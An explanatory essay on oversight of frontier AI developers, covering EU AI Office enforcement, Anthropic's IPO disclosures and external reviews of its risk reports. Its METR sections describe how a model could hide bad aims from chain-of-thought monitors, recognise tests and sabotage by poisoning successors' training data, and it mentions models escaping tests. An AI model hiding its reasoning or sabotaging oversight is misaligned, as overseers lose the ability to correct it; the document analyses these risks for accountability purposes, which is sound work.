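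The European Commission's *Article 92* contains the rules on evaluation. Unlike the British and American testing institutes, the AI Office can require access, and a company can be fined just for refusing.

*Article 93* also lets the European Commission make some pledges legally binding. If a company under scrutiny offers to adopt particular safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission can bind it to that offer by formal decision and close the case. The company can propose terms it finds acceptable, but it can no longer quietly drop them. The promises that OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote in earlier years would have been much harder to change after such a decision.

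The maximum fine in the European Commission's *Article 101* is large even for the biggest companies. Alphabet, Google's owner, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group's revenue, the limit would be 3% of that, or about $12 billion, which is some 12,000 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation. A real fine would probably be far smaller. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, the company has a right to respond first, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel the penalty.

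### The first months of enforcement

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only if those talks fail. Before August 2026 it had little choice, because it could not yet compel a company to answer.

The break-in at Hugging Face came to light only days before the new powers began. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. OpenAI filed a serious-incident report, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests the Act may not have required one. Outsiders cannot readily check whether OpenAI met the code's five-day deadline, because companies do not have to publish these reports.

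The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the recipients when she spoke to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In September a spokesman for the Commission told AI companies to "get their house in order" and reminded them that it could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

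By October it was public that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about their models' break-ins. The Office had judged that the documents they volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests were a modest step, but a voluntary testing institute in the same position could only have asked the companies again. By early December, the Commission had announced no fines or recalls under these powers.

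The October requests also raised the legal question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), and the answer could limit the whole system. Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers disagree. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market, so a company could argue that the Office has no authority over an unreleased model, whatever the model does.

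There are good replies to the narrower view. Article 55 requires companies to deal with risks that arise from a model's development as well as its sale. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules can also apply to a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a product it sells. The code's signatories also promised to manage risks throughout a model's life. But if courts took the narrower view, that part of the code would again have no legal force, and the Office could act on a dangerous model only once customers had it.

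Staffing is a more immediate constraint. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The safety chapter's drafters had wanted 100 people working on AI safety and 200 on the Act as a whole. They cited Britain's institute as an example to follow because it recruits experts in California and pays them far more than a normal government salary.

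The Office has help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert it to a dangerous model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. There are also channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Even so, a few dozen people will struggle to read every model report closely when the leading companies release new models every few weeks.

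### Reports that only the regulator reads

The code's most important design choice is that companies give their full framework and model report to the AI Office and not to the public. They must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The Office must keep what it receives confidential.

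Confidentiality is easiest to defend on security grounds. A complete report on a model's biological abilities, with sample answers, could help someone build a weapon, and a full description of a company's defences would help a thief. Competitors would also want to read one another's plans for the next six months.

Confidentiality should make companies more candid, too. The code requires a company to record where its safety argument might fail and when it broke its own rules. If the company had to publish that record, any lapse could turn up in a lawsuit or a rival's advertising, so its lawyers would keep the list short. A company may also hide things from a regulator that can fine it, but it can be punished for misleading the Office.

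The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator is doing its job. Bank supervision has had the same problem. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve knew about the problems but failed to make the bank fix them quickly enough. Because the warnings were confidential, depositors and journalists could not ask why.

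The AI Office could fail in the same way if it is overworked, or if it comes under political pressure like the pressure that briefly cut off Britain's institute from American models. The risk tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards cover the same four risks as the code, so if OpenAI followed the code, the Office should have received an assessment of each one. The public, including the Midas Project, cannot tell whether the Office has these assessments or, if it doesn't, whether anyone there noticed.

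The Office could safely disclose a good deal about how companies behave without publishing their full reports, which would be a poor remedy. For each model, it could state whether the report arrived on time, whether outside evaluators took part and, if not, which exemption the company used. The European Court of Auditors, which examines how well EU institutions do their work, could read a sample of the confidential reports and publish its opinion of how the Office handled them. The Court would need a firm legal right to the files, since the European Central Bank withheld some of its bank supervision records from it for years.

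## Anthropic's share prospectus and disclosure to investors

The European Union's AI Office keeps the companies' safety reports confidential, but anyone can read a prospectus, and investors who lose money because of a false statement in it can sue. Anthropic filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026. On 18 November, it priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began the next day. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

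### What a prospectus has to disclose

American securities law requires a company to tell investors the truth about whatever matters to the value of its shares, including the main risks, but it does not require the company to be safe. SEC staff read the draft and can ask for more detail, but they do not vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's filing states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The staff usually publish their questions and the company's answers at least 20 business days after a filing takes effect, so their correspondence with Anthropic could appear from mid-December.

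A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts should weigh the probability of an event that may never happen against its size. Suppose a company worth $500 billion learns from a test that its chance of a ruinous accident next year is 3%, not 1% as it had thought. The expected loss to shareholders has risen by $10 billion, and most of them would want to know.

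Investors have two main ways to sue. One is Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets people who bought shares in the offering sue over a false or misleading statement in the filing without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which led the sale, therefore had a reason to question Anthropic's safety claims, although a bank's lawyers can more easily confirm that a test took place than judge whether it was a good one.

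Damages depend on how far the shares fall below the offer price. If Anthropic's shares fell from $83 to $73 after a false claim was exposed, damages could in theory reach $9.8 billion, or 9,800 times California's largest fine for one violation of SB 53. Most cases settle for a small fraction of the maximum. Investors must also show that their shares came from the offering, which becomes difficult once insiders start selling their own shares on the same market.

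The other route is the SEC's general fraud rule, Rule 10b-5. It also covers statements outside the prospectus, such as blog posts and system cards, if investors could be expected to rely on them. Investors who sue must prove that the company lied or was reckless, and that the falsehood caused their loss. Now that Anthropic is listed, a false system card could cost it a great deal of money. The rule also protects people who buy shares in private companies such as OpenAI, but outsiders rarely see what those buyers were told.

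The SEC can bring its own cases without showing that any investor lost money. In September 2025 the SEC said it would no longer delay a share sale if the company's rules send investors' claims to private arbitration, so private suits may become rarer. Someone hurt by a model who owns no shares cannot sue under these laws.

### A specific claim and a vague one

Suppose an AI company sells shares at $100. Its prospectus states that an outside laboratory tested all four of last year's models for biological risks before their release, and that the company is "deeply committed to safety". In fact the laboratory tested only three. Six months later a criminal uses the fourth in an attempted attack, a newspaper discovers that the laboratory hadn't tested it, and the shares fall to $70.

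The company's own records prove that the claim about the laboratory is false. Investors would argue that the claim was material because customers left when they learned the truth. Investors could seek damages of up to $30 a share, less any part of the fall in the share price that the company can prove had another cause.

The company would probably not be held liable for the claim about commitment. Courts call such language puffery and assume that no reasonable investor relies on it. A judge also has no standard for deciding whether a commitment is "deep".

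Between these extremes, much depends on the wording:

| What the company wrote | What was true at the time | Could investors win? |
|---|---|---|
| "We believe our testing is adequate." | Its safety staff had reported in writing that it was not | Possibly; an opinion can mislead if the company hides facts that undercut it |
| "We may fail to test some models." | It had already failed to test one | Possibly; a company should not present a past event as a mere possibility |
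| "We have failed to test some models and may do so again." | It had failed to test one | Probably not; the investors had a fair warning |
| "We will test every future model." | It meant this, but later changed its mind | Probably not; the statement was honest when the company made it |

Securities law is a poor way to enforce a pledge mainly because, as the last row shows, it punishes a company for lying about its intentions but not for changing them.

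Lawyers therefore advise companies to describe their risks thoroughly and keep claims about their virtues vague. Judges developed a doctrine under which a specific warning protects a company when its forecasts turn out wrong. Congress added stronger protection for forecasts in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so the statute covers Anthropic's later reports but not its prospectus.

The SEC has penalized companies in other industries over false safety claims. After a dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed in Brazil in 2019, killing 270 people, the SEC alleged that Vale had obtained false safety certificates and told investors that all its dams were certified stable. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 over assurances it gave about the 737 MAX after a fatal crash. In both cases the claims were specific enough to test, but the SEC acted only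 after people had died.

### What Anthropic told investors

According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the risk factors in Anthropic's filing run to about 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's when Meta went public. The second-longest in that comparison, from the quantum computing company Quantinuum, ran to 50,400 words.

The warning about human extinction takes up very little of the filing's discussion of risk. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence, in which Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised", both inside the company and elsewhere, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

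Anthropic is more direct about its own products. It writes that its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It also says its safeguards are "incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Anthropic has a legal reason to include the words "have been", because federal appeals judges have allowed suits against Google's parent company and Facebook for describing a problem as hypothetical when it had already happened. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had broken into real systems during tests.

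Other passages in the prospectus affect how much readers should trust the company's future safety reports. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. Anthropic says its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" because models have become better at concealing their aims. It also says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

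Mills calls the prospectus unusually candid. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot", and notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Both descriptions are fair, since a document can contain many warnings and still play down the largest one. Some of Anthropic's leaders speak more bluntly. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Shortly before the filing, The State of AI reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, had put it above 10% within the decade. Hubinger also said the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

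A shareholder would find it hard to win a lawsuit arguing that "concerns have been raised" is a weak way to describe a chief executive's estimate of at least 10%. Amodei gave his figure in public, and courts ask whether a statement was misleading in light of everything investors already knew. An undisclosed internal test result that pointed the same way would be a much better basis for a suit.

The warnings did not deter investors, since the sale broke the record and the shares rose on their first day. Buyers may have thought the risks small, or they may have learned nothing new from the warnings because the company has talked about catastrophe for years.

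### What the filing commits Anthropic to

The prospectus commits Anthropic to very little beyond the truth of its statements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the edition in force when it listed, has detailed sections on risk reports and outside review. Shareholders could sue if Anthropic falsely told them that it had published a risk report on time. They would have no claim for fraud if it announced that it would stop publishing the reports, because it has always described the policy as voluntary. Including the commitment to pause, which the company dropped in February, in a prospectus would not have protected it any better.

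As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus, the company has told investors that it will accept embedded evaluators but will slow development only if the whole industry does. It has also told them that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Shareholders and the public can now compare any bolder promise with a document that the company's directors signed.

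Disclosure can also protect a company that decides to be careful. Anthropic told buyers on the cover of its prospectus that its directors must weigh more than shareholders' profits. An investor who read this before buying shares would struggle to claim they were deceived if the directors delayed a profitable model.

Anthropic must now file regular financial reports and announce some events quickly. A 2023 SEC rule requires a listed company to report a cyberattack on its own systems within four business days of deciding that the attack is material. The theft of a frontier model's weights would very likely qualify, whereas SB 53 requires a report of such a theft only once someone is hurt. The SEC rule would probably not apply if one of Anthropic's models broke into another company's systems, because those systems are not Anthropic's.

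### SpaceX and other listed developers

SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors took up 38 of the more than 250 pages in SpaceX's filing, compared with 93 of 335 in Anthropic's. SpaceX's 38 pages also covered its rocket and satellite businesses.

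A longer list of risks does not necessarily mean a more dangerous company, because the length depends on the company's lawyers and candour as well as its conduct. Anthropic's warnings are longer than the other company's, but the Future of Life Institute's graders ranked Anthropic as the safer of the two in July.

Older technology companies treat AI more like an ordinary business risk. Microsoft's annual reports, for example, warn of flawed algorithms, biased data and offensive output, mainly because these could lead to lawsuits or damage its reputation. That is reasonable for a company with many other sources of income. An accident that would ruin Anthropic might only lower Microsoft's earnings for a quarter, so the same danger can be material to Anthropic's investors and arguably immaterial to Microsoft's, even though it is equally serious for the victims.

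This makes investor disclosure a poor tool for comparing developers. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue for standardised AI disclosures, so that investors, insurers and customers can tell a careful company from a careless one. On a standard form, every developer might report how many models it released in the past year, how many of them an outsider tested before release, and how many times it lost control of one.

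### What the SEC has done so far

The SEC's best-known cases about AI concern companies that exaggerated what their technology could do:

- Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 in 2024 for falsely claiming to use AI in their services.
- Presto Automation, a listed company, settled in January 2025 over a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. It had said the system removed the need for staff to take orders, but most orders still needed human help. It paid no fine.
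- In April 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by passing off the work of human contractors as AI.

None of these cases required the SEC to understand a frontier model. Investigators could count the orders a person had handled. To show that a company's test for biological risks was inadequate, they would need outside experts, and the defendant would have its own. Checking whether a test took place at all is much easier, which is another reason to want specific claims.

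The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted in December 2025 to recommend that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their operations and customers. The disclosure about boards could be useful because it might reveal whether directors hear about failed safety tests. But the committee meant its proposal for every company that uses AI, and it does not cover the particular dangers of building a frontier model. The SEC does not have to adopt the proposal, and its chairman, Paul Atkins, has said he prefers to rely on existing rules about material information.

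David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, said on 30 October 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). Where companies fail to disclose material risks, he said, "enforcement will be present". He spoke four days after Anthropic's filing, but Prentice attributes the examination to fears of a financial bubble. His staff are likely to notice a false claim about revenue sooner than one about biological weapons.

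### A stock exchange that would require examinations

A stock exchange can set conditions for the companies it lists and delist those that break them. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, founded by the business author Eric Ries, wants to use this power for AI safety. It has asked the SEC to approve standards that would require a yearly independent examination of a company's AI risk policies and safeguards, along with public reporting, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026).

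This would fill a large gap in securities law, because no independent party currently checks the safety claims in a company's filings the way an accountant checks its profits. It would also go well beyond the exchange's existing principles, which LTSE's *Listing Standards* describes as a framework within which companies write policies that "reflect who you are". The examination will be much more useful if the examiner can criticise the policy as well as check compliance, and if the exchange has a say in choosing the examiner.

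The SEC must put the proposal out for public comment before it decides, as the SEC (2019) did with an earlier listing rule from the same exchange. If it approves the proposal, opponents could challenge the decision in court. In December 2024 a federal appeals court struck down a Nasdaq rule on disclosing the diversity of company boards, because the SEC had not shown that the rule served the purposes of the securities laws. Supporters of a safety standard have a better argument, since an accident at an AI company could make its shares worthless, but opponents would certainly cite the case.

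The harder problem is that no AI company has to list on the Long-Term Stock Exchange, and Anthropic chose Nasdaq. Few companies have joined the Long-Term Stock Exchange, although two software companies, Twilio and Asana, did so while keeping their listings on the New York Stock Exchange. Anthropic could do the same without leaving Nasdaq. It could also withdraw from the Long-Term Stock Exchange if an examiner proved too strict, but the withdrawal would be public and investors would ask about it. The standards would have far more force if Nasdaq copied them, but Nasdaq competes for listings with exchanges that might not adopt them.

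### Mine-safety records in financial reports

The best evidence that disclosure to investors can make a company safer comes from American mines. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people in April 2010. Three months later, Congress required mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include their safety records. They had to list serious violations, proposed fines and deaths for each mine. They also had four business days to announce any order to clear a mine because of imminent danger.

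Nearly all of this information was already public on the website of the government's mine inspectors, which made it possible to isolate the effect of putting it in front of investors. *The Real Effects of Mandated Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett, 2017) compared mines whose owners reported to the SEC with mines whose owners did not, before and after the law. Government inspectors became stricter with both groups after the explosion, so the comparison largely removes that effect.

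At the mines covered by the law, citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries fell by 13% relative to other mines. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%, which makes the result more believable. A mine could reduce its injury figures by not recording injuries, but that would not slow the work down as taking more care probably would.

Investors seem to have been part of the reason. Share prices and mutual funds' holdings changed in response to the safety information once it appeared in SEC reports. Executives may also have looked more closely at numbers they now had to sign off on.

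These are good results for such a cheap rule, but there are several reasons to doubt that AI companies would respond the same way. American mines record thousands of injuries every year, so managers, investors and researchers can all see whether safety is improving. Catastrophes are too rare to show this. If five AI companies each ran a 1% risk of causing one each year, the average wait for the first would be about 20 years, and a company could have a clean record throughout while taking terrible risks.

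Government inspectors visited the mines and issued the citations, and the same rules applied to every mine. Before an AI company could list violations in its financial report, somebody would have to find them. If companies did this themselves, the most diligent one would report the most problems, and its share price might fall.

For AI developers, the closest equivalent to a mine injury is a near miss, such as a loss of control during testing. OpenAI has had more than 80 of these, enough to track from one quarter to the next. A rule could require listed developers to count such incidents using a common definition, publish the count in every financial report, and have outside evaluators check the records. The mining study suggests that putting the count in a financial report would help even if the company had already published it elsewhere. It is uncertain whether fewer near misses would mean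 a lower risk of catastrophe. The Upper Big Branch mine had a long record of violations before it exploded, but a frontier model might do something disastrous that it had never come close to doing before.

### Costs to people who own no shares

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that a prospectus accounts for a disaster only to the extent that it would cost shareholders money, noting that job losses and rogue agents appear in the filing as possible costs to Anthropic. Anthropic even warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

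Tomei and colleagues use a standard formula that helps show how much difference this makes. An investment's risk-adjusted value is E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely outcomes vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. They point out that E(X) includes only the investor's own returns unless someone deliberately adds the costs to others.

An imaginary company is worth $1 trillion and has a 1% chance this year of an accident that would bankrupt it and do $50 trillion of damage to everyone else. A $20 billion safeguard would remove the risk. The public's expected loss is $500 billion, far more than the safeguard costs. But shareholders can lose only their $1 trillion, so their expected loss is $10 billion. With λ at 0.05, their dislike of the risk adds about $5 billion. The total is less than the cost of the safeguard, so they would be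 better off without it, even if the company had told them everything.

Large pension and index funds are a partial exception. They own shares in almost every company, so damage to the whole economy would hurt them, which gives them a financial reason to want the safeguard. At Anthropic, however, the founders can normally outvote them, so the funds could ask for the safeguard but not require it.

Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering harms to other people. He wants Anthropic to report who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He finds that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the erosion of workers' skills. His examples come from a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. They include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly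 flagged for fraud, and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material.

Some of these harms had nothing to do with Anthropic, which could fairly say that they do not belong in its prospectus. The proposal is stronger when limited to harms from a company's own products. It also has some basis in law, because Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic's disclosures of this kind describe its efforts rather than the results.

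Chakravorti argues that costs to the public eventually reach shareholders, through lawsuits, for example. Where they do, a false Public Risk Statement could be securities fraud, and investors would have a reason to sue over it. But the statement matters most for harms that will never cost the company anything, and investors would have no reason to sue over a false statement about those harms and no loss to claim. A legislature would have to authorize someone else to sue, such as a state attorney general, and let an outside examiner check the statement before the company publishes it.

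## Peer review of safety research, from Nature to company risk reports

Courts and securities regulators can establish whether an AI company ran a safety test, but they are badly placed to judge the test's quality. In science, peer reviewers usually make that judgment, but few of the documents in which AI companies argue that their models are safe go through peer review. Some companies instead submit their risk reports to external review on terms the companies set.

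### What reviewers can and cannot catch

A reviewer asks whether the method could answer the question, whether the reasoning holds, and whether the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon because it scored only 30% on a test of laboratory knowledge. A good reviewer would ask how human experts score on the same test and how hard the company tried to get the model's best answers. The reviewer would also ask why a low score on written questions should rule out useful help in a laboratory. The claim may be unsupported even if every number in the paper is accurate.

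Reviewers normally assume the numbers are accurate. They rarely see raw records and almost never repeat an experiment. They also don't check whether a company follows its own policy, which is the job of an audit.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a lapse in the filters it runs to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were not applied from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms. A peer reviewer of even an excellent paper on how well the filters work would have had no way of noticing this gap.

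Nobody seems to regularly track how much of the companies' safety research is peer reviewed. Their researchers submit papers to conferences, but the companies usually publish system cards and risk reports, which contain the claims that a release depends on, without peer review.

Peer review is too slow for deciding whether a particular model is ready for release. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, takes about four months to reach a decision on a paper, and a journal can take longer. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a review that began when GPT-5.6 came out would have finished after GPT-6 Astra was on sale. Peer review is better suited to assessing testing methods, which a company may use on successive models.

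### DeepSeek-R1 in Nature

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, on 20 January 2025 and submitted a paper about it to *Nature* in February. The journal published the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), on 17 September, almost eight months after the model's release. R1 was apparently the first major language model to go through peer review at a journal. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* calls DeepSeek's willingness to undergo peer review "a rarity for an AI company".

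Eight experts reviewed the paper, and *Nature* published their reports with the authors' replies. According to the journal's editorial, *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), the reviewers pointed out that the manuscript had too little about safety tests and did not estimate how easily someone could build an unsafe system on top of R1. DeepSeek added a section that explains how it tested the model's safety and compares the results with those of rival models. In the published version, Guo and colleagues rate R1 on its own as moderately safe, about level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also report that attacks designed to bypass safeguards made every model they tested much more likely to give harmful answers.

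One of the reviewers' two concerns about training data was that R1 might have seen the test questions during training, in which case a high score would show only that it had memorized the answers. DeepSeek described how it had searched its data for test questions and removed the matches. It also added results from tests released after R1.

The other concern was that DeepSeek might have trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, as media reports in January had suggested. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek told the referees R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which would have contained text written by other AI systems. It did not publish the training data, so the referees could judge whether its answer was plausible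 but could not verify it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the method suggested it worked without copying.

The review improved the paper but came too late to affect the release. People had already downloaded R1 millions of times, and DeepSeek had published an updated version in May. A company that wanted reviewers to influence a release would have to send them the safety tests beforehand.

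Some critics think *Nature* should have demanded more. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* summarises commentary objecting that DeepSeek disclosed too little about its training data for others to reproduce the work, and that its safety evaluations were limited. Both complaints are fair. But *Nature* had no power over DeepSeek except to reject the paper, and the company could have withdrawn it if the questions had become too intrusive. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reports that Chinese social media users celebrated DeepSeek as the first company of its kind to pass peer review. This prestige is the main thing a journal can offer an AI company, and it will attract companies that expect to pass.

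### METR's review of a sabotage report

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has done more public external reviews of risk reports than anyone else. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the nonprofit, which relies on donations. It is best known for measuring the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person.

In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on whether its models might sabotage the company or its users. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model would act on its own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the data used to train its successors. Anthropic published the report as practice for obligations it might later take on, together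 with an internal review and one by METR.

Anthropic chose METR as the reviewer and gave it a draft on 20 August, about ten weeks before publication. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what the reviewers saw: the full text with the planned redactions, the internal review, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that the model had not crossed a danger threshold. METR also listed the assumptions its judgment would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one.

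METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving just as badly, which would mislead anyone who monitors it by reading its reasoning. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

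This is the best evidence so far that external review can correct a company's case for the safety of its models. Anthropic had not looked closely enough until someone outside the company asked, though it does not seem to have been hiding anything. A journal referee with only the finished paper would probably not have known to ask.

METR's main disagreement with the report was about the same weakness. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. The reviewers replied that hiding a bad aim might not be a complex task, because a model could learn not to mention it. They also thought the model might recognise a test without writing that it had, which would make its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. They still agreed the risk was low, mainly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much damage.

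An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. Anthropic redacted details of how it trains its models and filters their data. METR was free to comment on these redactions and found them reasonable. METR also persuaded Anthropic to tell readers what kind of evidence it had withheld about the differences between its models.

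METR could not check everything, and a company that set out to deceive its reviewers could probably have done so. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, to compare their accounts with the official one. It managed to interview only one before publication, and found no substantial inconsistency. It also could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into each model.

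### A survey of 16 employees

METR was more critical of the next risk report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer show its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey's faults. The most important question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so even 16 answers of "Unlikely" could not show that the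 chance was very low.

Five employees did not tick that box at first. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressured anyone strongly, but it received only summaries of the conversations. People may also be more reluctant to give an alarming answer to a colleague than on a form. Employees learned from the survey's title and opening lines that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and METR thought this might have nudged them towards reassuring answers.

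Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate AI research. The reviewers' broader objection was that AI could still speed up progress dramatically if it ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. The reviewers relied heavily on their own tests and on the public having used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Evidence from public use is available only after release, so it could not have informed the decision to release the model.

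METR's review took from early March to late April. By the time METR finished, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the February report did not cover. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it made no redactions. METR expected Anthropic to correct the account of the survey, and wrote a second version of its review that assumed the correction. It still recommended that people read the original, in which METR (2026) says Anthropic counted the missing answer as a "no".

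### More access and heavier redactions

Anthropic changed the terms in October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team "employee-like access" and also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish. It can still require redactions in categories defined in advance, such as customers' data, legal advice and the design of its models, but METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

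Not all of METR's recent work has had these advantages. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal copy of its August report, under an older agreement that included a veto. METR (2026) received no payment for its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, and had ten business days with the model. It relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

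The newest review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November. It agreed that Anthropic's models had posed a low risk of catastrophe in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Much of the dispute seems to concern whether AI had doubled Anthropic's rate of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up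 of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private report. The public statement was defensible, but few readers would have guessed from it that Anthropic's estimate was so close to two.

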